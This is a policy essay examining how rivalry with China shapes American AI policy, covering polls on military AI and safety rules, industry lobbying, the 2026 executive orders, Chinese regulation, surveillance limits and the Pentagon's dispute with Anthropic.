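Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a 2026 experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the enemy in a scenario was an aggressive state or a terrorist group had no significant effect on support for using the weapons. If great-power rivalry had a particular influence on people, the hostile state should have affected their support more. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets did affect support, in much the same way in all four countries. Chinese respondents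 were the most supportive overall.

This result suggests that a state adversary does not make people more willing to accept autonomous weapons than another kind of enemy does, at least when the state is unnamed. It does not contradict the earlier experiments, because both scenarios in this study included an enemy and the question was about using weapons rather than developing them to keep up.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from finding evacuation routes to a defence system that destroys enemy units by itself. Respondents in every country rated the defence system least appropriate, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in Britain.

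In every country surveyed, even Taiwan, trust in China to behave responsibly was unrelated to support for military AI. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive, with each point of distrust associated with about 0.05 points more support. A person's general opinion of AI mattered far more, with each point of belief in AI's benefits associated with 0.45 points more support. Each point of willingness to use military force was associated with 0.17 points more support.

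Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what they had predicted. They suggest that some respondents may reason as in a security dilemma, believing that if AI is dangerous and other states will have it, their own army should have it too. They also offer a simpler explanation, that people who pay attention to AI see both its dangers and its uses. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

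The missing link with China does not necessarily contradict DiGiuseppe and colleagues' finding that Americans who perceived competition from other countries were more favourable to lethal AI weapons. Distrusting a country is different from believing that it is ahead in, or even working on, a particular weapon. In the experiments that changed people's views, participants received news of a weapons programme. There is much less evidence that ill feeling towards China has the same effect.

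### Why the polls seem to disagree

Two pollsters' findings on domestic AI policy seem to conflict. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public shares the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters would choose stricter rules even if that gave China the lead.

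In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 people to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6. The same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at least a 6. RAND did not ask people to choose between leadership and safety, so a respondent could answer 10 to both questions and still want every model tested before release. Calling AI leadership "must-win" implies that people would make sacrifices for it, and RAND did not measure whether they would.

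Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) appears to show less enthusiasm. In June 2026, only 43% of 3,488 adults said it was extremely or very important for America to lead. Another 34% called it somewhat important, bringing the total to 77%, close to RAND's figure. Most of the apparent gap comes from which responses each organisation included in its figure.

Other polls did make people choose, including Gallup's 2025 survey, which Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* covers a poll from March 2025, and Balara (2025) reported one for Fox News that December. Swartz's figures come from a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026.

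| Poll | The cost of choosing rules or care | For rules or care | For speed or fewer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | Slower innovation | 62% | 20% |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall), spring 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News (Balara), December 2025 | Less rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| Change Research (Swartz), April 2026 | Possibly losing the lead to China | A majority | A minority |

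Most of these questions are worded in a way that favors caution. Change Research asked in 2025 about rules that make AI "safe and fair", which few people would oppose, and Gallup asked about maintaining rules without naming any. The stated downsides are also mild. Voters in 2026 weighed the possibility of losing a lead, which is easier to accept than a Chinese weapon that America cannot match. Even that downside may not be real for many people, since someone who believes the lead is already gone gives up nothing by agreeing to risk it. Pew Research Center found that 36% of Americans think China is already ahead in AI, while 12% think America is.

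Still, support for rules persists when people hear some of the arguments against them. Respondents to the Maryland survey read five arguments for testing important AI systems before release and five against. Most found each opposing argument convincing, yet 79% favoured the tests, including 84% of Republicans. But none of the opposing arguments mentioned China, even though politicians use that argument most often. In a poll by America's New Majority Project that did raise it, opinion on rapid AI development reportedly shifted after people considered China becoming the world leader. This before-and-after comparison by a politically aligned pollster is weak evidence, but it suggests that the China argument can reduce support for rules.

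As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a randomized experiment on whether mentioning China changes support for a safety rule. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a suitable method, a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge invented policies whose features vary at random. But it tested which kinds of AI regulation people in seven countries prefer, not the effect of an appeal to rivalry. In its ordinary survey questions, support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, a group that includes both supposed rivals.

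### From opinion to policy

Rivalry framing could plausibly weaken restraint on military AI through public opinion. A government that wants autonomous weapons can expect more public support if it can point to a foreign programme, which takes little rhetorical skill.

Rivalry may also affect public opinion on exports. Using evidence from Taiwan, whose chip industry gives it leverage over others, Singer (2024) found in *Public Opinion and National Security* that people become more willing to bear economic costs when they face technological competition from an adversary. Most American voters in the March 2025 Change Research poll also supported slowing China's AI development. Such voters would probably accept a refusal to sell China advanced chips. They might also accept controls much broader than security requires, which could weaken the government's restraint in imposing them.

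Voters want America to lead in AI, but when pollsters make them choose between leading and safety rules for AI developers, most prefer the rules. In spring 2025, while Gallup found 80% in favour of keeping safety rules, the House of Representatives was moving to pass the ten-year ban on state AI rules. If the rivalry framing has weakened safety rules, it is unlikely to have done so mainly through public demand. It more likely worked through company lobbying and the views of officials, because a legislator can use the China argument to justify a vote that most constituents would not have asked for.

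The public's preference may also be too weak to stop such a vote. These polls record which of two options people pick, but give little evidence of whether they would punish a politician who picked the other. Horowitz noted that most people know little about foreign policy issues and don't follow them closely, which allows political leaders to shape public opinion. The same inattention may also allow leaders to ignore public opinion on AI rules.

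## The China argument against rules for AI developers

Technology companies and their investors have made the China argument against AI rules to Congress, state legislatures and the White House since at least 2018, in testimony, written submissions, advertisements and phone calls. The argument has probably helped to delay or narrow some rules, but the companies and investors have also lost several of the fights in which they relied on it most.

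### From one hearing to a standard reply

On April 10, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. According to Transformer, he called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and argued that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, its companies would fall behind Chinese competitors working under different rules. In case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, he had also prepared notes warning that this would strengthen Chinese companies, according to Abiri.

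AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, which covers 2017 to 2023, documents how other people soon used the same argument against quite different rules. In May 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, answered calls for antitrust action by saying that nobody was going to break up the Chinese tech giants. In September 2021 twelve former security officials warned that antitrust bills would help China, and their ties to large technology companies emerged a week later. In April 2023 a senator and an executive of the defence contractor Palantir used the argument to oppose a proposed pause in AI development.

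AI Now, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, chose the entries. They show that companies and their allies often used the argument, but not that it changed any votes. One entry records President Biden making the opposite argument in July 2021, when he ordered agencies to promote competition at home and said that tolerating American monopolies was the wrong answer to foreign ones.

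*When the Chips are Down* (2026), the paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim on which Transformer based its article, describes how companies invoked China to obtain military contracts, tighter export controls and public money as well as lighter rules. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, sought billions of dollars of public money for the company, telling American intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

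In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used the argument to campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The firm, which invests heavily in AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to lobby their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were, not that it would help China. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

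OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan used the argument most thoroughly. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that every policy proposal invoked the country, from building data centres faster to loosening copyright limits on training data. OpenAI warned that state AI laws could weaken national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models, the most capable at any given time.

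Anthropic also invoked China and American dominance in its submission, but it asked the government to develop the ability to test any powerful AI system quickly. So a company can accept the premise of a race and still ask for more scrutiny.

Companies' positions on regulation also changed faster than the rivalry with China did. In 2023 Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later he was lobbying against what the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* calls a minor safety provision. China was already a strong competitor when he testified, so its strength alone cannot explain the reversal. AI Now attributes such changes to the political mood in Washington, though OpenAI could reply that supporting regulation in general did not commit it to every provision.

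### The attempt to suspend state laws

The argument faced a national test in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In May Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", where he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Altman testified there in favour of sensible regulation "that does not slow us down". The House passed the ban on May 22 as part of a large budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Despite warnings about China, many Republican state officials had opposed the ban because they wanted to keep their own powers.

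After Congress declined to override state AI laws with federal law, known as pre-emption, the administration tried to do so through executive action. It first threatened states' federal AI funding in the Action Plan. In December 2025, Trump issued an order on federal pre-emption (Lathrop GPM, *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, 2026). A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and conditions on federal funding, which can discourage states from passing new rules even if they never overturn existing ones.

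Companies also took the argument to voters. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race in 2025. Its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead". That August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain AI superiority.

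The November 2026 midterms were a setback for that effort. Rowe (2026) reports in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* that the White House called off the panel after sweeping Democratic victories, which the headline described as "anti-AI". Many issues affect midterm elections, so this is only weak evidence that voters punish politicians over AI, though it is stronger than the evidence from the polls.

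### The order Trump called off

The clearest case of the argument reaching a decision-maker began with Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), Anthropic limited the model's release because it feared hackers could use it against critical infrastructure. The Trump administration drafted an executive order in response, and *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the leaked text.

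Most of the draft directed federal agencies to strengthen their own networks. Under a section on developers, the National Security Agency (NSA) would lead a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities and decide which counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government up to 90 days of access to such a model before releasing it. The government and the developer would also pick trusted partners, who could use the model early to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. The draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The section largely extended testing agreements the Commerce Department had already signed with leading companies.

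On Wednesday, May 20, 2026, the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing of an AI executive order the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he had disliked "certain aspects" of the order. He said that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) printed fuller remarks, in which he also praised AI for creating jobs and said the order "could have been a blocker".

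David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March, had called the president that morning. According to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026), officials had thought Sacks supported the order until he began raising concerns the night before. He warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt America in its race with China, and that a voluntary review could later become compulsory.

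Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* attributes the postponement to Musk and Zuckerberg as well as Sacks, and reports that economic officials and the vice president's staff were sympathetic to the industry's objections. Musk denied responsibility. Trump reportedly spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg on Thursday afternoon, after he had announced the postponement. If so, those calls may explain why the order stayed on hold, but not why he cancelled the ceremony. The industry was also divided, since OpenAI and Anthropic supported voluntary vetting.

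Other explanations do not involve China. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", and that only "doomers", a dismissive term for people who fear disaster from AI, wanted the order (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Some of Nextgov's sources said that several chief executives could not attend. A scheduling problem might postpone a ceremony, but it would not make a president criticise the text or shorten the review. Trump's dislike of regulation is more plausible, and it fits with what he said in public, because citing China is a more respectable way for a president to reject a rule than saying he dislikes rules.

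Twelve days later, on June 2, he privately signed an order after all. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls its text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes, one to the review period and one to the Commerce Department's role.

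| | Draft of May 2026 | Order of June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Who leads on the threshold for covered models | NSA | NSA |
| Commerce Department's role | Consultation with the director of its standards institute | Consultation with the commerce secretary, through that director |

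The signed text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) mentions "global AI dominance" and theft by adversaries but never names China. The 30-day period comes before a company releases its model to other trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

The China argument did not stop the order. Trump signed nearly the same document on June 2, when America was no less concerned with its lead than it had been on May 21. The lobbying delayed the order by less than two weeks and shortened the review period by 60 days, although some in the industry had wanted a review period of only 14 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, judged that Sacks had won on timing but lost the larger fight.

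This may understate what the argument achieved. Frazier and Rozenshtein observe that in this administration a voluntary system is "the ceiling" of AI policy rather than the floor. The drafters had ruled out licensing before Sacks's phone call, presumably because they expected the objection. If officials stop proposing binding rules because they expect the China argument, it has most of its effect before anyone makes it. That effect is hard to measure because there are no drafts of the rules officials chose not to write.

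The president also faced pressure from the other side. Days before the cancelled ceremony, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures had urged him to make testing mandatory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. Earlier that spring, Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". He evidently saw no contradiction between winning the race and letting the government examine new models.

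### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The administration kept looking for ways to oversee developers after June. It circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body of frontier companies, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By September, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

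On September 29, Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The accord came out of a White House lunch held as OpenAI was postponing a new model over safety concerns and calls for an AI slowdown were growing, according to The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026).

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had started thinking about the pledge a week earlier, at a state dinner. The dinner was for China's president, Xi Jinping, and Zuckerberg pitched the idea there before drafting the text, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon came to the lunch but did not sign.

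Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Zuckerberg's part in both episodes suggests that he objected less to safety commitments than to who would control them. The May draft gave the NSA a say in which models needed review, while he wrote the first draft of the September accord himself. But much had changed in between, including the public mood, and he may have preferred a mild pledge to the laws Congress might otherwise pass.

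Some members of Congress want binding rules. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a Transformer article from December 2026, describes three major proposals, none of them yet law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws, unlike the ban that the House passed in 2025. Sacks's fear that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review was therefore a reasonable forecast, although alarm about AI prompted these proposals more than the June order did.

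Politicians also use China to argue for rules. Abiri finds the race framing in both parties, but Democrats tend to add that well-designed guardrails would strengthen American leadership. In his farewell address, Biden warned that AI needed safeguards and insisted that America, not China, must lead. The June order rests on a similar combination, since a government that fears foreign hackers has a good reason to see a powerful hacking tool before they do. Such security arguments support testing models for dangers an adversary could exploit much more than they support rules on discrimination, privacy or market power, where a foreign threat is harder to identify.

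### Whether giving up rules buys security

Abiri calls the underlying bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters hold that each month gained adds more to national security than any oversight could, so the country should win first and regulate afterwards. This makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow developers substantially, and if reaching the frontier quickly makes the country safer on balance. Abiri thinks all three premises are false, but the evidence is less one-sided.

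Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index for the first premise. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. America had roughly ten times as much computing power as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment that year, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who take their know-how to new employers.

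The exam scores exaggerate how much China caught up, because the leading models had little room left to improve on an old test. The figures are also nearly two years old. In July 2026, Späth still found open models closing the gap within months. As of December, the best open models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American ones. Public rankings may also understate the American lead, since they leave out models that companies hold back, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

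A deeper problem with Abiri's inference is that the leader may stay a few months ahead for years, even if followers match each new model within months. His evidence counts strongly against the hope that America can win once and then relax, but it doesn't show that a permanent six-month lead is worthless.

Some rules burden companies more than others. Abiri's best examples come from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let start-ups test products under supervision, and the average time to authorise them fell by 40%. Firms that completed the tests also raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though stronger firms were probably more likely to complete them. In America, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave the regulator deadlines and let it charge fees. But a ten-month review of an AI model could still outlast America's lead.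 Abiri also acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank banking law raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

The June order is much lighter than any of these because it delays only a model's release, along with the revenue and the lessons that come from customers. While the government examines a model, its developer can train the next one and use the finished one for its own research. If America is six months ahead, a 90-day pause in development would use up half of that lead, and a 30-day pause a sixth. A rule that limited a company's internal use of its models would also slow it far more in a race than a delayed release, because internal use is where AI can speed up the making of better AI.

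Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing computing power. America has ten times as much as China, and its advantage is still growing, so it can tolerate some slowdown from rules. If rules wasted a tenth of American capacity, which is more than any safety test would plausibly use, America would still have nine times as much as China.

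People who want to protect the lead have a good reply, and Frazier and Rozenshtein concede part of it, although they supported the order. A company that takes part in a 90-day review ships later than one that doesn't. The testers may also fall behind, since six models once came out within three months. If a lead lasts only months, as Abiri insists, each month of delay uses up a larger share of it. Voluntary rules can become compulsory, and officials who choose which companies get early access can favour their friends. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress that AI could pose grave threats to national security within two or three years, but also that an American pause would hand power to adversaries who do not share American values. On this view, caution is valuable, but a country can safely be cautious only when it is ahead.

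The China argument is strongest against long reviews with no fixed deadline. It is weak against requirements to publish safety plans or report accidents, because these barely delay a release, but the ban on state AI rules proposed in 2025 would have blocked both kinds of rule.

Mythos is a good test of the third premise, that speed brings security. Anthropic's lead let it hold back a dangerous tool while others repaired their systems, which it probably could not have done if a rival had been about to release an equally capable model. That supports Amodei's view that being ahead matters. But the benefit came from slowing down once the company was ahead. If Anthropic had released the model immediately to stay ahead, hackers would have had it as soon as defenders did.

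A lead can therefore give a country time to prepare, but it makes the country safer only if somebody uses that time. Companies may do so voluntarily, as Anthropic did. In a tight race, though, the most careful company puts itself at a disadvantage, a problem that Armstrong and colleagues modelled. A short review that applied to every leading developer would place the same burden on all of them. The June order lets each developer opt out, so it solves only part of the problem.

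### How China regulates its own developers

In January 2025 Sacks praised Trump for scrapping Biden's AI order, which he said had hamstrung American companies without asking "whether China would do the same". China was already regulating its own developers. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public. Providers must register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and follow "core socialist values".

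Competition did soften those rules. The draft would have required a licence for every service and made providers guarantee that their training data and output were true. Officials dropped both requirements from the final version. Abiri recounts that Reuters judged this version "far less onerous" and linked it to Beijing's wish to support the industry. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China has been strategically lenient to help its companies compete. Outsiders have to infer these motives from speeches and successive drafts, because Chinese officials do not deliberate in public.

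Under similar pressure, Beijing scaled back its mandatory checks on AI models but kept them in place, while Washington argued over whether to have voluntary ones. The Chinese rules undercut the claim that Chinese developers face none, but they don't prove that Beijing takes the dangers of advanced AI more seriously than Washington does. The Communist Party had its own reason to keep the checks, because it wants to control what chatbots tell people. A model that satisfies a Chinese censor can still help someone attack a hospital's network.

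The checks were slow at first, and Baidu's chatbot ERNIE waited about six months for its assessment. Once officials had standardised the paperwork, most leading models cleared the process within weeks, and by March 2025 China had registered 346 generative AI services. Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones on Chatbot Arena between January 2024 and February 2025, while Chinese developers worked under these mandatory checks and American developers had no federal equivalent. The checks may have slowed Chinese companies, but they did not stop them from catching up.

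## Governments' own use of AI for surveillance and war

Governments also have to decide how far to limit the use of AI by their own police, spies and soldiers. Rivalry could loosen or tighten these limits. A government might drop them because its rival has none and keeping them looks like a handicap (the imitation effect), or it might keep or add limits to look different from its rival (the contrast effect).

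Officials' statements about China help show whether either effect was at work. Their stated reasons aren't always the real ones. They also sometimes avoid naming China for diplomatic reasons, so vaguer words such as "adversaries" count too. But the China argument is respectable in Washington and appeals to both parties, so when officials expand surveillance without making that argument, they probably didn't need it.

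### Whether China's data collection gives it an advantage

In *AI Can Thrive in Open Societies* (Schneier on Security, 2019), the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes an argument for imitating China that he had heard from foreign-policy experts and the defence establishment. They argued that because AI systems learn from data, China would train better systems and win. The Chinese state, they said, gathers data on its citizens with few restrictions and can link it through a national ID number that most services demand, while American privacy limits prevent anything similar.

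Schneier replies that more data does not automatically produce a better system. A facial recognition program trained only on white men will do badly on everyone else, however large the dataset. Progress also depends on better algorithms and better ways of scoring their results. DeepMind's AlphaGo was trained on a huge number of human games before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later, its successor AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself. Schneier concludes that "surveillance is not justified by the needs of machine learning".

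Go is a convenient example for Schneier because a program can generate unlimited practice games from the rules, but it can't generate real faces that way. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), the economist David Yang describes research on how Chinese companies came to dominate facial recognition. Companies that build this software for local police departments receive large amounts of surveillance data from them. Yang and his colleagues concluded that authoritarian states may have an inherent advantage in this field, which is strong evidence against Schneier's broader claim.

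The advantage is narrow, though. Companies train the most capable general models largely on text and code, and in December 2026 American companies still had the strongest ones, despite having no Chinese-style police archive to train them on. If America gave up its privacy limits to catch up, it would mainly get better at watching people. A 2019 opinion piece in The Intercept said that "second place sounds more than fine" and complained that those who warned of falling behind in this technology rarely explained why America should want to lead in it.

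Competition over data can also lead to tighter limits on selling it. According to CSET's *How to Tackle the Data Collection Behind China's AI Ambitions*, China took some of its data illicitly from American companies and systems. In 2024 President Biden ordered restrictions on selling Americans' sensitive data in bulk to China and other hostile countries, and the Justice Department's rule took effect the next year. The rule protects Americans' privacy only against foreign buyers, and American agencies can still buy such data from brokers.

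The case for imitating a rival is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A Chinese drone that reacts faster than an American one could sink an American ship, whereas a Chinese camera network does not endanger people in the United States. A military that keeps a human in every decision may therefore be at a disadvantage in battle.

### The Cold War precedent for contrast

The historian Mary Dudziak's *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) examines the best-known case of a government trying to contrast itself with a rival. After the Second World War, Soviet propaganda publicised lynchings and segregation to audiences in Asia and Africa whose support the United States sought. American diplomats reported that the stories were doing damage. In December 1952 the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to consider racial discrimination in the context of "the present world struggle between freedom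 and tyranny". When the Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, the government's Voice of America quickly broadcast the news abroad. Three years later, President Eisenhower sent troops to protect black students in Little Rock and told Americans that their enemies were gloating over the episode.

Dudziak credits the Cold War with only part of the reform. Black activists and their lawyers had been fighting segregation for decades, and the rivalry gave federal officials an extra reason to take their side. Because those officials cared about America's image, they were more willing to support formal legal equality than deeper economic change. The rivalry also led them to silence critics. The State Department took away the singer Paul Robeson's passport in 1950, partly because he criticised American racism abroad. By the later 1960s, the Vietnam War mattered more to America's reputation,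 and the diplomatic pressure for reform faded.

The contrast with the Soviet Union helped reform in America because foreigners could see segregation, Moscow kept publicising it, and American officials wanted those foreigners' approval. But foreigners cannot judge a classified surveillance programme until someone leaks it, so a government can gain the reputation it wants by publishing good rules, whether or not its agencies follow them.

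### The 2024 list of prohibited uses

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25; Biden, 2024) shows both effects. Biden warned that unless the government moved with "responsible speed", America risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". He also warned that misused AI could "bolster authoritarianism worldwide", and told agencies to protect privacy and civil rights and to draw up a list of forbidden uses. In its summary, the White House said that agencies must use AI "only in ways that align with democratic values". This is contrast reasoning, although the contrast is with authoritarian government in general.

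The list appeared the same day in the Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It had nine items. One barred agencies from removing humans from decisions essential to a president's use of nuclear weapons, a principle that Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed the following month. For other uses, the framework demanded safeguards such as testing, risk assessments and human oversight. The two categories were often close together:

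| Subject | Banned | Allowed with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as faces | Inferring religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometrics alone | Identifying or tracking people in real time from biometrics alone |
| Speech and security | Tracking people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights | Classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or other security threat |
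| Immigration | Letting AI make the final decision on asylum or entry | Letting AI strongly influence that decision |

So the contrast with China was real but modest. An American agency could still use facial recognition to track a person through a crowd, the use most people associate with Chinese surveillance. Some of the bans covered only conduct that was already unlawful. An agency's chief AI officer could waive individual safeguards, though not the bans, for up to a year at a time and could renew the waiver. The framework left autonomous weapons to a separate Pentagon directive.

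On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum the list was based on and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives two reasons, neither of which concerns China. It says the old memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The second complaint was probably about Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court.

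The new policy does address China elsewhere. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that Trump also wanted to protect American models from Chinese distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Protecting models from China is unrelated to whether an American agency may use AI to infer people's emotions, another of the banned uses.

Observers disagreed about how much restraint survived. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a more careful approach in this memorandum and the June 2 order on frontier models. Both readings have some basis. According to IANS's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026), Trump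 told agencies to make their systems "robust, steerable, controllable", which commanders worried about malfunctions would welcome. Protection for citizens looks weaker. NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* (2026) reports that the memorandum forbids using AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance. But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, while parts of the 2024 list went beyond it.

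Trump also wrote of keeping an edge over "our adversaries and strategic competitors", nearly the same phrase Biden had used. Although both presidents cited the same competition, Biden ordered a list of forbidden uses and Trump withdrew the basis for it. Their different views of civil-rights rules and executive power explain the change better than rivalry does.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy

Rivalry influenced the military's own plans much more clearly. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025. The strategy described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wanted soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute,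 and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

Hegseth also told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not fully do what people intend. This resembles the choice in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where a team gives up some safety for a better chance of finishing first.

The strategy's public text refers to "adversaries" and an "AI arms race" but never names China. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* interprets the strategy as partly a response to China's military buildup, which is reasonable, since no other adversary is close to the United States in AI. Hegseth claimed only that America had to move faster, not that China had dropped its own limits, so this isn't strictly a case of imitation. But the result is the same, because moving faster leaves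 less time for testing.

Hegseth gave a different reason for the strategy's most contested instruction, that every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". He said that suppliers' usage policies could limit lawful military operations. The instruction appears under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", beside a ban on models with "ideological 'tuning'".

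### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic for such terms since the autumn of 2025, before the strategy existed. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions on its AI model, Claude, but insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In all nine countries surveyed by Jungherr and colleagues, lethal autonomous warfare was the kind of military AI that people liked least.

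Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these written limits, and it could not see what the military asked Claude to do. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work and gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right about the law, a contract allowing all lawful uses would allow much of the surveillance he feared.

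On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Within hours, its competitor OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon.

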